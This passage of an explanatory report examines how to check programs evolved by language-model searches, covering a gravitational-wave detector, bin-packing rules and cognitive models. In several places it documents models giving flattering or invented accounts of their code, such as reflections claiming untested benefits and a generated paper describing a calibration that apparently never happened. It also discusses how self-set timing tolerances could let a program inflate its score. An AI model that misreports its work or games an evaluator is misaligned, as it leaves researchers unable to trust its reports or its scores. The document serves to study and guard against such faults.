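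- Work out the smallest and largest value that each expression can take on real input, and compare them with any limits in the code and with the range in the description.
- Look for constants in disguise, meaning formulas that return the same number for all the data in question. Note what kind of data would make them vary, since the program's behaviour there is untested.
- For each condition, find an input that would trigger it. If the data contain no such input, the branch never fires and can't explain the score.
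- Look up every named method and write its textbook formula next to the lines that claim the name. For library functions, use the documentation of the exact version the program ran on.
- Follow each intermediate result through to the output before judging its effect, because a later step may cancel it.

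## Checking the explanations a model writes about its own code

The node-486 program comes with other explanations besides its comments. Every program in the search has a one-sentence design idea and a short description, and a language model writes reflections on why one program scored higher than another. Wang and Zeng add a tree that shows which programs each one came from. A laboratory trying to understand the program will start with this material because it is easier to read than 200 lines of Python. The reliability of each text depends on what information the model had when it wrote it.

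### What the model had seen

Wang and Zeng print their prompts, so a reader can work out what information the model had when it wrote each explanation. The prompts tell the model to state its design idea in a sentence before the function, so the sentence is a plan, and the code that follows may differ from it. The model writes the comments along with the code, before anyone has run it.

The model next receives a prompt stating that the design idea "cannot fully represent what the algorithm does" and requesting a new description in fewer than three sentences. This description is better evidence because the model now has the finished code. But the model has no results, and the prompt includes a recommendation to refer back to the design idea, so a wrong label there can easily carry over into the new description.

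Reflections come closest to explaining the code. In the most common operation, which combines two programs, DeepSeek-R1 receives both, one marked as suboptimal and the other as optimised. It has to extract three to five transferable rules, with concrete parameter values from the better program. Wang and Zeng write in the main text that reflection finds strengths and weaknesses "through systematic evaluation across diverse signal conditions", but the prompt they print contains no such evaluation. It doesn't list missed injections or false triggers, or include a plot of the ranking statistic. The model therefore has to infer from the code why one program did better.

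Later prompts reuse old reflections with scores attached. One prompt labels its long-term reflections as having passed "statistical significance validation", though Wang and Zeng don't describe any procedure for this. A prompt can therefore present a guess from a few generations earlier as an established result.

### Prompts that demand novelty

When the model combines two parent programs, Wang and Zeng require it to add at least three elements that neither parent has, plus "1 breakthrough enhancement with mathematical justification". The model must also resolve two fundamental limitations and demonstrate a gain over both parents, but it can't demonstrate a gain because it can't run the code.

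A model that follows these instructions will produce something labelled novel, whether or not the program needs it. The node-486 program contains a variable named `novel_weight`, but it is a single number per segment, so it can't change the order of the triggers within a segment. Other labels also match the prompts. One prompt includes a request for "detector synergy mechanisms", and a comment in the code reads "Cross-detector synergy". The code also has labels for adaptive parameters, multi-scale analysis, wavelets and robust estimators, all of which are recommended in the page of advice. One comment ends with "(reflection-guided)", which indicates where the idea for the line came from but doesn't describe what the line computes.

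Some of these labels are accurate. For example, the program uses medians, which are robust estimators. The demands may also help the search, which needs variety. But they also encouraged the model to write "adaptive" wherever it could, so the word is weak evidence that anything in the code adapts.

### One reflection and the evidence for it

Wang and Zeng print one full reflection next to the program, along with the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering. The reflection compares two versions of the pipeline and lists five improvements. The fourth is the boost, the factor that depends on how sharply the phase agreement between the detectors varies across frequencies. According to the reflection, the boost "amplifies genuine gravitational wave signatures while suppressing noise artifacts".

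In its preliminary reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 had called the same boost "another parameter adjustment", and nothing it wrote between that and its answer supports the claim about signals and noise. Similarly, it called the wavelet validation "a parameterization change" in its reasoning but described it in the answer as "reducing false positives while maintaining detection efficiency". The descriptions of the edits are specific, and a reader can check them against the code. The boost, for example, does use a tanh function with a factor of 5. The model states the benefits just as confidently but gives no evidence for them.

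Wang and Zeng report no test of these benefits. They compare the scores of programs with and without each technique, but a technique can appear in high-scoring programs without amplifying or suppressing anything. The comparison also relies on a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to identify which techniques each of the 877 programs contained. Wang and Zeng removed the comments before measuring how diverse the programs were, but they don't mention doing so before this step. If the comments stayed in, DeepSeek-R1 could have counted a program as using Tikhonov regularization solely because of a comment.

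There is also too little evidence for the reflection's explanation, which attributes a single difference in score between two programs to five changes. Those changes can be included or left out in 32 combinations, and the comparison covers only two. One of the five may account for the whole gain, or the gain may come from a sixth change that the reflection omits. Some of the five may even have lowered the score.

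A false reflection could still help the search by suggesting edits worth trying. The published comparisons don't show whether this happens. ReEvo, which writes reflections, averaged 1,083 on the detection task, and MCTS-AHD, which doesn't, averaged 1,678, but the two systems differ in many other ways.

### What the tree of ancestors records

The search tree is more reliable than the model's explanations because its links record what the search did. For each program, it gives the score, the parent, the kind of prompt, and the other programs included in that prompt. Readers can trace a line of code back to the program where it first appeared. They can also use the tree to rule out an explanation that credits a technique with a score increase that happened before the technique was introduced.

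It is tempting to go further and read the tree as a list of causes. Wang and Zeng mark five "key algorithmic breakthroughs" at the nodes where five techniques first appear. In a separate analysis, they list five large jumps in score during the same run. Putting the two lists together gives this:

| Node | Gain over its immediate predecessor | Marked technique that first appears there |
|---|---|---|
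| 69 | 640 | None |
| 151 | 371 | Curvature boosting |
| 211 | 910 | None |
| 333 | 1,046 | Savitzky-Golay filter |
| 486 | 457 | None |

The other three techniques arrived at nodes 12, 28 and 140, where there was no jump. Of the 3,423 points gained in the five jumps, 2,007, or nearly 60%, came at nodes where no new technique appeared. Wang and Zeng describe node 486 as the culmination of all five techniques. A new combination of techniques might explain a jump, but a different threshold or constant might too. Finding out would require comparing the program at a node such as 211 line by line with its predecessor, which the tree makes possible, and then testing the differences.

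### How accurate model-written explanations are

Models have become good at describing code. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) reports that one of the earliest evaluations found explanations by OpenAI's Codex to be correct 67.2% of the time. For *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two reviewers each checked 210 explanations that GPT-5.4 wrote about 30 functions. One rated 97.6% fully correct and the other 99.5%. For DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, a smaller relative of the model behind Wang and Zeng's reflections, the figures were 58% and 66%.

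*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) reports on 986 hand-graded explanations of security flaws. OpenAI's models scored zero for correctness on 6.1 to 6.8% of them, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did so on less than 1.2%.

The reviewers in these studies judged statements about what code does, which they could largely check by reading the code. Whether a boost suppresses noise depends on the data, so nobody can check that by reading the code. The high marks therefore apply only to the part of a reflection that describes the edits.

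Even descriptions of edits can be wrong. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) studied 23,247 pull requests (proposed code changes with a description attached). Their detector flagged 1.7% as having descriptions highly inconsistent with the code, with rates ranging from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. They also classified 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions by hand. The most common fault was claiming a change that the agent had not made (45.4%), and 22% left out significant changes.

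The true rate may well be higher than 1.7%, because the detector caught only 55% of the clearly misaligned descriptions in a hand-checked sample. It would also miss the kind of error found in the node-486 program. Gong and colleagues designed it to check whether the description is long enough for the amount of code changed, whether the file types it mentions were among those changed, and whether its wording suits the task. The comment "PSD stationarity measure", above a line that measures how jagged the spectrum is, could pass all three checks.

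A longer explanation isn't necessarily more reliable. Zhao and colleagues' ResearchEVO system writes a whole paper about the winning program, a stage they call "post-hoc rationalization". In one example, the search found four factors for adjusting a decoder, a program that infers which errors occurred in a quantum computer. One factor is 1.0, so it has no effect. The generated paper gives physical reasons for the factors and describes a calibration in which each constant "was varied on a validation set". This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues' statement that the search discovered the factors purely by optimising the score. The system checks that every citation matches a real paper, but this check can't detect an invented procedure.

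Zhao and colleagues give better support for their other example, a method for training neural networks to solve physical equations. They removed each of its three components in turn, and the error rose every time.

### Tools for inspecting a search

Reading hundreds of programs and their explanations is hard work, so some researchers have built tools to help. *EvoMaestro*, from a November 2026 conference, presents a tool that draws the whole search as a circular tree, summarises the strategies tried so far, and includes a chat assistant that explains code line by line. Twelve people, mostly graduate students, used this tool and the web interface of ShinkaEvolve for 25 minutes each, on searches of about 50 programs. Their tasks included describing the main strategies and identifying programs that exploited weaknesses in the evaluator.

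On a seven-point scale, participants rated their understanding at 6.20 on average with the new tool and 4.65 with the old one. They also reported a lower mental workload with the new tool. The chat assistant's explanations got the highest rating of any item, 6.42.

These ratings measure how well people felt they understood. *EvoMaestro* gives no score for whether participants described the strategies correctly or found the right programs, although the tasks would have allowed one. A fluent but wrong explanation could raise the ratings as much as a correct one, and the developers warn that the generated text "may be plausible yet incorrect". By default, the tool groups programs by the model's stated reasoning. Users can switch to grouping by code, which is better for checking explanations because if two programs have nearly the same code but very different explanations, at least one explanation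 is suspect.

The developers also describe how a co-author used the tool for seven days on a network-routing problem. The generated summary said that the best programs adapted their number of attempts, and he wondered whether they were using all 50 seconds allowed. He looked up the running times of the top candidates, and the longest was 20 seconds. He told the model to keep searching until just before the limit, and the score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. The summary was useful here because he treated it as a lead to check against a measurement.

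### Turning a sentence into a prediction

A laboratory can test every explanatory sentence it intends to rely on by turning it into a prediction that a small experiment could refute. Three more claims from the printed reflection serve as examples.

| Claim | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The smoothing adapts to noise that changes over time | The coefficient α differs between steady and changing segments | α stays close to 0.80 in both |
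| A variable lambda prevents over-smoothing | Fixing lambda at 0.01 changes which injections the program finds | The program finds the same injections |
| The wavelet validation reduces false positives | It rejects some candidates in pure noise | It rejects none |

Each test needs a few extra lines of code and one or two runs. If no result could count against a sentence, such as one about "cross-detector synergy", the sentence explains nothing and the laboratory can ignore it.

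*AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) describes a similar approach in software engineering, a system that explains bugs partly through tests that a computer can run. With GPT-5-mini, 246 of its 477 initial tests (52%) were correct. After the system revised some tests and discarded others, 318 of the remaining 433 (73%) were correct. Explanations in this form are easier to correct, but a person still has to check that each test matches the claim.

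The reflection and the code lead to opposite predictions about the boost. If the boost amplifies signals and suppresses noise, as the reflection claims, it should be larger when a signal is present. But the arithmetic in the previous section showed that it is larger in noise, at about 1.66, than when the phases agree. If a signal aligns the phases across a continuous two-fifths of the frequencies, with equal weights and no delay between the detectors, the phase agreement varies less across frequencies and the boost drops to about 1.43.

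Without the boost, this signal would raise the average of |cos Δφ| from 0.64 to 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.78, an increase of about 23%. With the boost, the product rises from 1.06 to 0.78 × 1.43 = 1.12, which is the 6% increase given earlier. The random scatter is about 4%, so the boost makes an otherwise clear signal hard to distinguish from the scatter.

The quickest test is to record the boost throughout a segment with injections, then compare its average during the injections with its average elsewhere. The comparison should use loud injections, since at least a third of the injections in this dataset are very faint. If the boost is no higher during the loud injections, the reflection is wrong about how the boost works.

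A further test is to replace the boost with a constant 1.66 and score the program again, which takes 10 to 20 minutes. The score should fall if the reflection is right and rise if the arithmetic is right. However, the program calculates each trigger's timing tolerance from the same statistic, and the evaluator uses those tolerances, so the edit could change the score without changing how well the program detects signals. Giving every trigger the same fixed tolerance in both versions avoids this. If the score then barely changes, both predictions are wrong, and the high score probably comes from something other than the boost.

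## Testing whether a person can learn from the code how it works

The predictions in the last section each test a single sentence. It is harder to test whether someone can learn how a method works by studying the whole program. The most thorough attempt so far is a study on bin packing that Herrmann and Pallez posted in October 2025 and finished in June 2026. They checked the claim by Romera-Paredes and colleagues that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable".

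They judge interpretability by how well and how easily people can predict what a method will do, following a 2016 definition by Been Kim and colleagues. For bin packing, they ask whether someone looking only at the code could have predicted that it would beat the standard rule. This is a demanding version of the test because predicting how a rule will do over thousands of items requires some idea of why it works, whereas anyone with a calculator can work out where it will put the next item.

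### The old rules and the evolved ones

Three old rules serve as a baseline. BestFit, the rule FunSearch started from, puts an item into the bin where it fits most tightly. FirstFit uses the first bin on the list that has room, and WorstFit uses the bin with the most free space. All three open a new bin only if the item fits nowhere else.

Herrmann and Pallez examined three evolved rules, two of them from FunSearch. The first, c12, is a list of if-statements for bins of capacity 150, where every item size from 20 to 100 is equally likely. The second, c14, is for bins of capacity 100 and items from a Weibull distribution, which here is roughly a bell curve with an average near 40 and about 8% of items below 20. A later system, Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), evolved the third rule for the same Weibull items. In EoH, the language model writes an idea in words alongside each piece of code.

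### Working c12 by hand

Suppose an item of 60 arrives and three bins in use have 65, 75 and 90 units free. A new bin is also available.

| Free space before | Left after adding the item | Score from c12 |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 5 | 2 |
| 75 | 15 | 0.97 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.99 |
| 150 (new bin) | 90 | 0.99 |

c12 puts the item in the bin that would have 5 units left, as BestFit would. Without that bin, BestFit takes the bin with 75 units free, leaving 15, while c12 takes the one with 90 free, leaving 30. A new bin has the same score as the one with 90 free, but c12 takes the first of the tied bins on the list. If the bin with 90 free were missing too, c12 would open a new bin rather than use the one with 75 free.

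This wastes less space than it appears to, because no item is smaller than 20. A bin with 15 or 5 units left cannot take another item, but leaving 15 wastes a tenth of the bin and leaving 5 wastes only a thirtieth. A bin with 30 units left can still take any item from 20 to 30, which is 11 of the 81 possible sizes, or about one item in seven. So c12 accepts small losses and otherwise keeps bins open.

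To check this reading, Herrmann and Pallez wrote a simpler rule that uses BestFit for remainders below 7 and FirstFit for remainders above 21. They ran both on 1,000 sequences of 500 items. The simpler rule used exactly as many bins as c12 on 68.8% of the sequences and differed by one bin on the rest. Both beat BestFit by about 2% on average. Herrmann and Pallez concluded that c12 was relatively easy to interpret.

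### Why c14 resists reading

c14 has fewer steps than c12, but it is much harder to follow. For an item of size s and a bin with b units free, it first computes

f = (b − c)² / s + b² / s² + b² / s³

where c is the bin capacity. It then makes f negative for every bin except one that the item would fill exactly. Since f mostly falls as b grows, the emptiest bin now ranks highest unless there is an exact fit. A reader who stopped here would conclude that c14 gives nearly every item its own bin, which would be a terrible rule.

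The last line subtracts the score of the previous bin on the list from each bin's score, even though the two bins are unrelated. The first bin has none before it, so it keeps its own score. For an item of size 40 and two bins in use with 45 and 70 units free, the values of f are 76.9 and 25.6, and the value for a new bin is 6.4.

| Order on the list | First bin's score | Second bin's score | New bin's score | Choice |
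|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 free, then 70 free | −76.9 | 51.3 | 19.2 | The bin with 70 free |
| 70 free, then 45 free | −25.6 | −51.3 | 70.5 | The new bin |

The item and the bins are the same in both rows, yet c14 opens a new bin in only one of them. To predict what c14 usually does, a reader would have to know how the bins tend to be ordered after thousands of items, and nothing in the code indicates that.

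Herrmann and Pallez say that interpretation from the code alone ends at this line, and from there they treated c14 as a black box. They noticed that it favours nearly empty bins, as WorstFit does, so they ran both rules on 50,000 items and compared the decisions one by one. When both rules put an item in a partly filled bin, it was usually the same bin. But c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit did not, mainly when WorstFit's choice would have left less than about 20 units free.

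In plain words, if an item fills some bin exactly, c14 puts it there. Otherwise, it uses the bin WorstFit would choose if more than about 20 units would remain, and opens a new bin if not. This description is approximate. In the example above, it predicts that c14 will choose the bin with 70 free for both orders, which is wrong for one of them.

The number 20 appears nowhere in the code. Herrmann and Pallez needed expertise in scheduling to find it, as well as several failed attempts that they leave out of their account. They point out that they would have studied a neural network the same way, so having the source code gave them no advantage.

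### How far algebra gets with EoH

Herrmann and Pallez also judge the EoH rule largely hard to explain, but here a reader can get further than they suggest. The rule doesn't depend on neighbouring bins. If r is the space that would be left, the score is

(s + r) / ((eʳ + 0.7) × eʳ) + s√r / (s + r)

plus 0.5 if the bin's free space is more than four times the size of the item.

The left-hand term is large only for very tight fits. For an item of 40, it is 23.5 when the bin would have no space left, 4.4 when it would have one unit left and 0.7 when it would have two. The right-hand term peaks when r equals s and has the same value at r as at s²/r. A new bin would have 60 units left after taking the item, so it scores the same as a bin that would have 1,600 / 60, or about 27. EoH therefore puts the item into a bin that would have 0 or 1 unit left or, failing that, one that would have at least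 27. If every open bin with room for the item would have between 2 and 26 units left, EoH opens a new one.

That is the same pattern as in c12. The threshold isn't written in this code either, but a reader can derive it as s² / (100 − s). It varies with the item, from 13 for an item of 30 to 27 for an item of 40. The comments are less helpful. One describes the extra 0.5 as a term "to penalize large bins", but adding it to the score makes bins with a lot of free space more attractive.

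So a patient reader can predict where EoH will put most items, but can't tell from the formula why avoiding the middle range saves bins. To understand why, the reader has to look at the items and notice that few of them would fit into a gap of that size.

### Replacing the evolved rules with two thresholds

All three rules seem to rely on the same principle, and Herrmann and Pallez turned it into a rule with two numbers, a and b:

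1. If the item would leave at most a units in some bin, use the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, consider only the bins that would have at least about b units left, and choose among them with FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

They tried many values of a and b on each kind of item, with these results:

| Items | Best version | Average gain over the evolved rule | Average gain over BestFit |
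|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 100, all sizes equally likely | a = 5, b = 24, with FirstFit | 0.71% over c12 | 2.71% |
| Weibull | a = 1, b = 21, with WorstFit | 0.12% over c14, 0.15% over EoH | 3.39% |

The gains over the evolved rules are small, and the one over c14 is tiny. Even matching c12, c14 and EoH would have made the point, since two numbers are much easier to understand than eleven if-statements or c14's subtraction. Several other pairs of values did nearly as well, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice. Tuning took a few minutes on a laptop, while the searches behind the evolved rules needed thousands to millions of requests to a language model.

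It also makes sense that the best values of the threshold b lie a little above the smallest item size. In the uniform case, a gap of 21 units can take only items of 20 or 21 units, which are 2 of the 81 possible sizes.

### Where the explanation says the rules should fail

The principle depends on having few small items, because small items would fill the gaps that the rules avoid leaving. It also depends on having many items in total, so that the bins kept open get used.

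The condition about numbers explains why c12 loses to BestFit on average with fewer than 90 items, and why c14 falls behind by even more on short sequences. The original FunSearch results also fit this account. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested their rule on four sets of problems with progressively more items. On the smallest problems, BestFit used 5.81% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 5.30% more. On the largest, the figures were 4.94% and 2.47%. They correctly took this as a sign that the rule generalises to larger problems, but the same trend means that its advantage shrinks with fewer items, which leads to the failure below 90.

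Older theory supports the condition about small items. When item sizes are spread uniformly between zero and some maximum no larger than half a bin, BestFit wastes only a constant amount of space however many items arrive, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on uniform distributions whose smallest size is above zero. They suspect that nobody had thought the question important, in which case beating BestFit on those distributions was less of an achievement than it sounded.

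The two-threshold rule has the same weaknesses as the evolved ones. If all the items are smaller than b, it can need up to c / (c − b) times as many bins as the best possible packing, where c is the bin capacity. With c = 150 and b = 24, that is up to 19% more bins.

Herrmann and Pallez found that the best version of their rule outperformed all the evolved ones on other uniform and Weibull distributions. On one Weibull distribution with larger items, c14 did so badly that its results didn't fit on the chart. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because they chose new thresholds for their rule on every distribution while c12, c14 and EoH kept their original constants. Running FunSearch again on each distribution might have closed the gap. Still, knowing which numbers to change is useful, and users can't learn that from c14.

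### What the evolved rules contributed

Herrmann and Pallez conclude that bin packing provides too little evidence that language models contributed a scientific idea, but there is a good case for the opposite conclusion.

The simple rule came from studying the evolved ones. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had proposed this division of labour, in which the search produces a solution and researchers look for features of interest in it. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that their study seems to support it. They also concede that knowing a better rule than BestFit existed may have helped them find one. Researchers usually don't know whether there is anything to find.

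Romera-Paredes and colleagues had also described the strategy in words in 2023, writing that several evolved rules use the fullest bins only when the fit is very tight and otherwise leave more space, which avoids small gaps that are unlikely to be filled. Their description covers most of the two-threshold rule. Herrmann and Pallez added the numbers, the role of the smallest item and the conditions under which the rule fails. Even so, by October 2025 they had found no other work that built on the evolved rules themselves, although 91 of the papers citing FunSearch mentioned bin packing.

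The study is a limited test of what people can learn from code. It covers two expert readers and three rules for one problem. The readers already knew that the rules beat BestFit, and nobody wrote down predictions before seeing the scores. On this evidence, c12 largely passes, c14 fails, and EoH lies in between. People would call all three programs interpretable because their code is readable, but that label is little help in judging whether a person can learn from a particular program how it works.

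### Choosing the simplest program that fits

Researchers can search for simple programs from the start instead of simplifying a program afterwards. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict a player's next move in rock-paper-scissors. Their data included 129,087 choices by 411 people, who played games of 300 rounds against bots with exploitable patterns. Four language models also played against the same bots, making 90,000 choices each.

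AlphaEvolve scored each program on how well it predicted held-out games and on its Halstead effort, a standard estimate of how hard code is to understand. With N₁ operators (such as plus signs) and N₂ operands (such as variables) in total, of which n₁ and n₂ are distinct, the effort is

(N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂) × (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂)

Many programs predicted almost equally well but differed greatly in complexity. Wang and colleagues therefore studied the simplest of those that scored within 0.005 of the best score.

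Each of the chosen programs learns the value of its own moves and keeps a record of the opponent's. The program for humans counts how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash count how often one move follows another, and the one for OpenAI's GPT 5.1 keeps an even larger table. This difference might explain why these three models won more often than people, especially against two bots that people could barely beat.

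Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses and don't claim that players think this way. They tested whether the programs capture real differences between players by fitting each program's parameters to the other players' data. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 predicted the other two models' moves almost as well as those of the model they were evolved for. The human program predicted the language models' moves less well than the models' own programs did, and those programs predicted human moves less well than the human program did.

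Halstead effort is only a rough guide because it counts symbols without measuring what they do. c14 has few symbols, yet its most confusing step is a single subtraction. A simple, accurate program can also be wrong about the mechanism. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, warn that an evolved model of human choices may use outcomes that the person had not yet seen. This can happen by accident in Python, where an index of −1 refers to the last entry in a list, so the program's first prediction might use the final trial.

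Kwon and colleagues' system looks for such leaks by corrupting the data after a randomly chosen trial and checking that the prediction for that trial stays the same. It also prompts the language model to remove redundant parameters, because if a change in one parameter can offset a change in another, neither measures anything definite about a person. When Kwon and colleagues turned off the check for leaks and similar faults, the models tended to violate the structure of the task, and their parameters matched independent psychological measures less consistently.

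### Learning about animals from evolved programs

The best evidence that evolved code can teach scientists something comes from experiments on learning, in which a person or animal repeatedly chooses between options whose rewards change over time. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used FunSearch to evolve programs that predict the choices of three species. The programs outperformed the best existing models for each species.

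In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) evolved programs to predict choices in five datasets from humans, rats, flies and monkeys. They first optimized for accuracy alone. The resulting programs predicted choices about as well as neural networks did, but they were long and repetitive, with nearly 13 times the Halstead effort of models written by experts. A further search then simplified the programs while keeping accuracy above a set threshold. Programs from the lowest threshold had about a tenth of the original Halstead effort and were easy to understand. Programs from the middle threshold took moderate work to understand, and Kasenberg and colleagues often could not fully understand programs from the highest.

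Reading the simpler programs led to some surprising predictions. In the human experiment, people chose among four keys and received between 1 and 100 points. In standard models, each reward moves a key's value slightly up or down, so recent high rewards from a key should all encourage a person to stay with it. In the evolved programs, the latest reward replaces the chosen key's old value, while the values of the other keys drift towards the recent average.

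Suppose someone presses the same key twice and gets 90 points, then 50. The program replaces that key's value of 90 with 50, but the 90 has already raised the average, and with it the values of the other three keys. The program therefore predicts that a higher last reward makes people more likely to press the same key again, while higher earlier rewards from that key make them more likely to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this pattern in the data and found it.

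Two of the programs also had an unusual rule about habit that lets a single press of another key erase the tendency to repeat a choice. This implies that, beyond a certain length, a longer run of one choice makes a return to it after an interruption less likely. Standard models predict the opposite, but the data again matched the evolved programs.

Despite these successes, Kasenberg and colleagues at first misread the code. They thought the programs updated the chosen key's value gradually. It took automatic ablations, which simplify or remove one operation at a time, for them to realise that the new reward simply replaced the old value. The surprising prediction depended on correcting this mistake.

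Both patterns also came from re-analysing existing data, which the programs had partly evolved to fit. A new experiment would be a stronger test, and Kasenberg and colleagues say the ultimate test is to predict a very different kind of result, such as brain recordings. Most of the programs for the monkeys track an image's novelty separately from its expected reward, so researchers could look for a separate signal of each in the brain.

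### Asking for a general rule

Physicists and mathematicians have also learned from generated code, mostly when they asked for a rule that covers many cases. In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to write Python programs that design optical experiments, each meant to put a group of photons into a particular quantum state. The model received the first three states of a family, with four, six and eight photons, and had to write one program that would work for any number.

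The model solved six of the 20 families tested. Two of these had no previously known general design, and the repeated part of the code shows which building block to add as the number of photons grows. For another six families, the best program produced the first three states perfectly but got later ones wrong. All 12 programs would have scored perfectly on the examples, and only the larger cases revealed which had captured the intended pattern. One of the failed programs also added crystals to the experiment that contributed nothing to the state, much like the unused branches in c12.

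In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that the way they posed a problem mattered. In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for one good object, such as a dense packing of shapes. These programs are hard to interpret, although mathematicians can study the objects they find. In generalizer mode, the program has to construct a solution for any size of the problem. This is harder, but one such construction inspired a new paper by Terence Tao, a co-author of the study. An AI system proved another construction correct, and another system formalised the proof in Lean.

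FunSearch's cap sets also came from programs that build their solutions. Besides the symmetry in the admissible sets, Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the program for the 512-point set checks whether positions equally far from the two ends of a vector hold the same entry. This helped them write an explicit construction of the set by hand. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), one researcher says of FunSearch's solutions, "When I study them, I learn something."

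A detection program has to work on data nobody has seen, so it resembles a general rule more than a single object. But the search that produced the node-486 program never tested it on new kinds of data or rewarded simplicity, so nothing in the search favored code that people could learn from.

### The test as a procedure

Researchers don't necessarily read evolved code closely. In interviews for *EvoMaestro*, eight engineers and graduate students looked at a search with 50 programs and consistently reported that they couldn't work out the strategy from raw code and scores. "There is lots of information, but none of it helps me understand," one said. A co-author with long experience of such searches routinely pasted the code into ChatGPT and asked for the idea. A laboratory needs a more deliberate approach to find out whether it understands a program, and the cases above suggest four steps.

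1. Predict before running. Give the code and a description of the data to someone who hasn't seen the scores. Ask what the program will do with particular inputs, where it will beat the standard method and where it will lose, and write the answers down. For the node-486 program, the code suggests that it should find more of the loud injections that reach both detectors at nearly the same moment than of equally loud ones with a delay of several milliseconds.

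2. Simplify. Write the shortest program that should behave the same way if the reading is right, and compare the two case by case, since two programs can get similar scores for different reasons. A simplified node-486 program would replace its three supposedly adaptive settings with constants and skip the wavelet validation. It should report almost the same triggers as the original.

3. Vary the conditions. Change whatever the explanation says is important, and include a case in which the method should fail. Herrmann and Pallez shortened the sequences until c12 lost to BestFit, which is better evidence for their account than another win on long sequences would have been.

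4. See whether the idea transfers. Describe it in a few sentences to a colleague who hasn't seen the code, and ask for a method for a related problem. With bin packing, "avoid gaps slightly too small for the smallest item" is enough to choose sensible thresholds for a new range of sizes. If the colleague's version works only with constants copied from the original program, the explanation is missing something.

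## Checking that the score measures what it seems to

An explanation of why a program works is worthless if the program's results come from a fault in the scoring. This could be true of the node-486 program, because its code reads like that of a poor detector, yet it scored 20% above the best alternative. The scoring therefore needs to be checked as closely as the program. Wang and Zeng took their scoring method from MLGWSC-1, the 2022 challenge that Schäfer and colleagues organised.

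### From a list of triggers to one number

Koloniari, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) report in *Robustness of Sensitivity Evaluations for Gravitational Wave Detection Algorithms* that the challenge month has 95,719 injections, about one every 27 seconds. A program processes the noise with and without these injections and returns three numbers for each trigger: a time, a ranking statistic, and a timing tolerance in seconds.

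1. It picks a value r of the ranking statistic and computes the false-alarm rate F = n / T, where n is the number of noise-only triggers above r and T is the length of the data.
2. It takes the triggers above r in the injected data. An injection counts as found if the gap between its time and a trigger's time is no larger than that trigger's tolerance.
3. It converts the found injections into a sensitive volume, V = (4/3)πD³ × (1/N) × Σ (Mᵢ / M_max)^(5/2). The sum runs over the found injections, N is the number of all injections, and D is the largest distance at which the organisers placed any.
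4. It converts the volume into a sensitive distance, d = (3V / 4π)^(1/3), and repeats the process for other values of r.

M is the chirp mass, a combination of the two black-hole masses that largely determines how loud the signal is. The organisers placed light pairs closer than heavy ones, because distant light pairs would be too faint to detect. The light pairs therefore cover a smaller volume, and the factor with the power 5/2 corrects for that.

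The result is a curve of sensitive distance against false-alarm rate, and the search loop maximised the area under it between 4 and 1,000 false alarms a month. The lower limit reflects the seven days of data, in which one false alarm is a rate of 4.3 a month. Wang and Zeng write the score as an integral over the false-alarm rate, but their numbers only fit an integral over its base-10 logarithm. One program has a sensitive distance of 1,932.0 megaparsecs (Mpc) at every rate. Its score of 4,559 is 2.36 times that distance, and the base-10 logarithm of 1,000 / 4.3 is almost the same, at 2.37. Dividing a score by 2.36 therefore gives an average distance, which is about 2,220 Mpc for the node-486 program and 1,725 Mpc for PyCBC.

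The organisers' code release *gwastro/ml-mock-data-challenge-1* (2022) fixed a bug in this procedure that could count an injection as found several times, which biased the sensitivity estimate. The bias would be largest for a program that reports many triggers with wide tolerances. Wang and Zeng do not name the version of the evaluator they used.

### A tolerance that each program sets

Schäfer and colleagues let every program choose its own timing tolerances but warned that this freedom "can be abused". The chance that a trigger at a random time matches an injection is about twice the tolerance divided by 27 seconds. Wang and Zeng's seed program gives every trigger a tolerance of 10 seconds, so a random trigger has a 20 / 27 = 74% chance of a match, compared with 1.5% for a tolerance of 0.2 seconds.

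The estimate below is of the score a program would get if it detected nothing and reported triggers at random. It uses the range of masses and distances in the challenge.

| False alarms a month | Seed program (Mpc) | Random triggers, ±10 s (Mpc) | Random triggers, ±0.2 s (Mpc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 787 | 860 | 235 |
| 100 | 368 | 400 | 110 |
| 10 | 238 | 185 | 50 |
| 4.3 | 158 | 140 | 40 |

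Random triggers with the wide tolerance would score about 940 in total, and the seed scored 926, so the seed probably detects almost nothing. For programs with that tolerance, a score near 900 is roughly the bottom of the scale, and two of the five runs never rose far above it.

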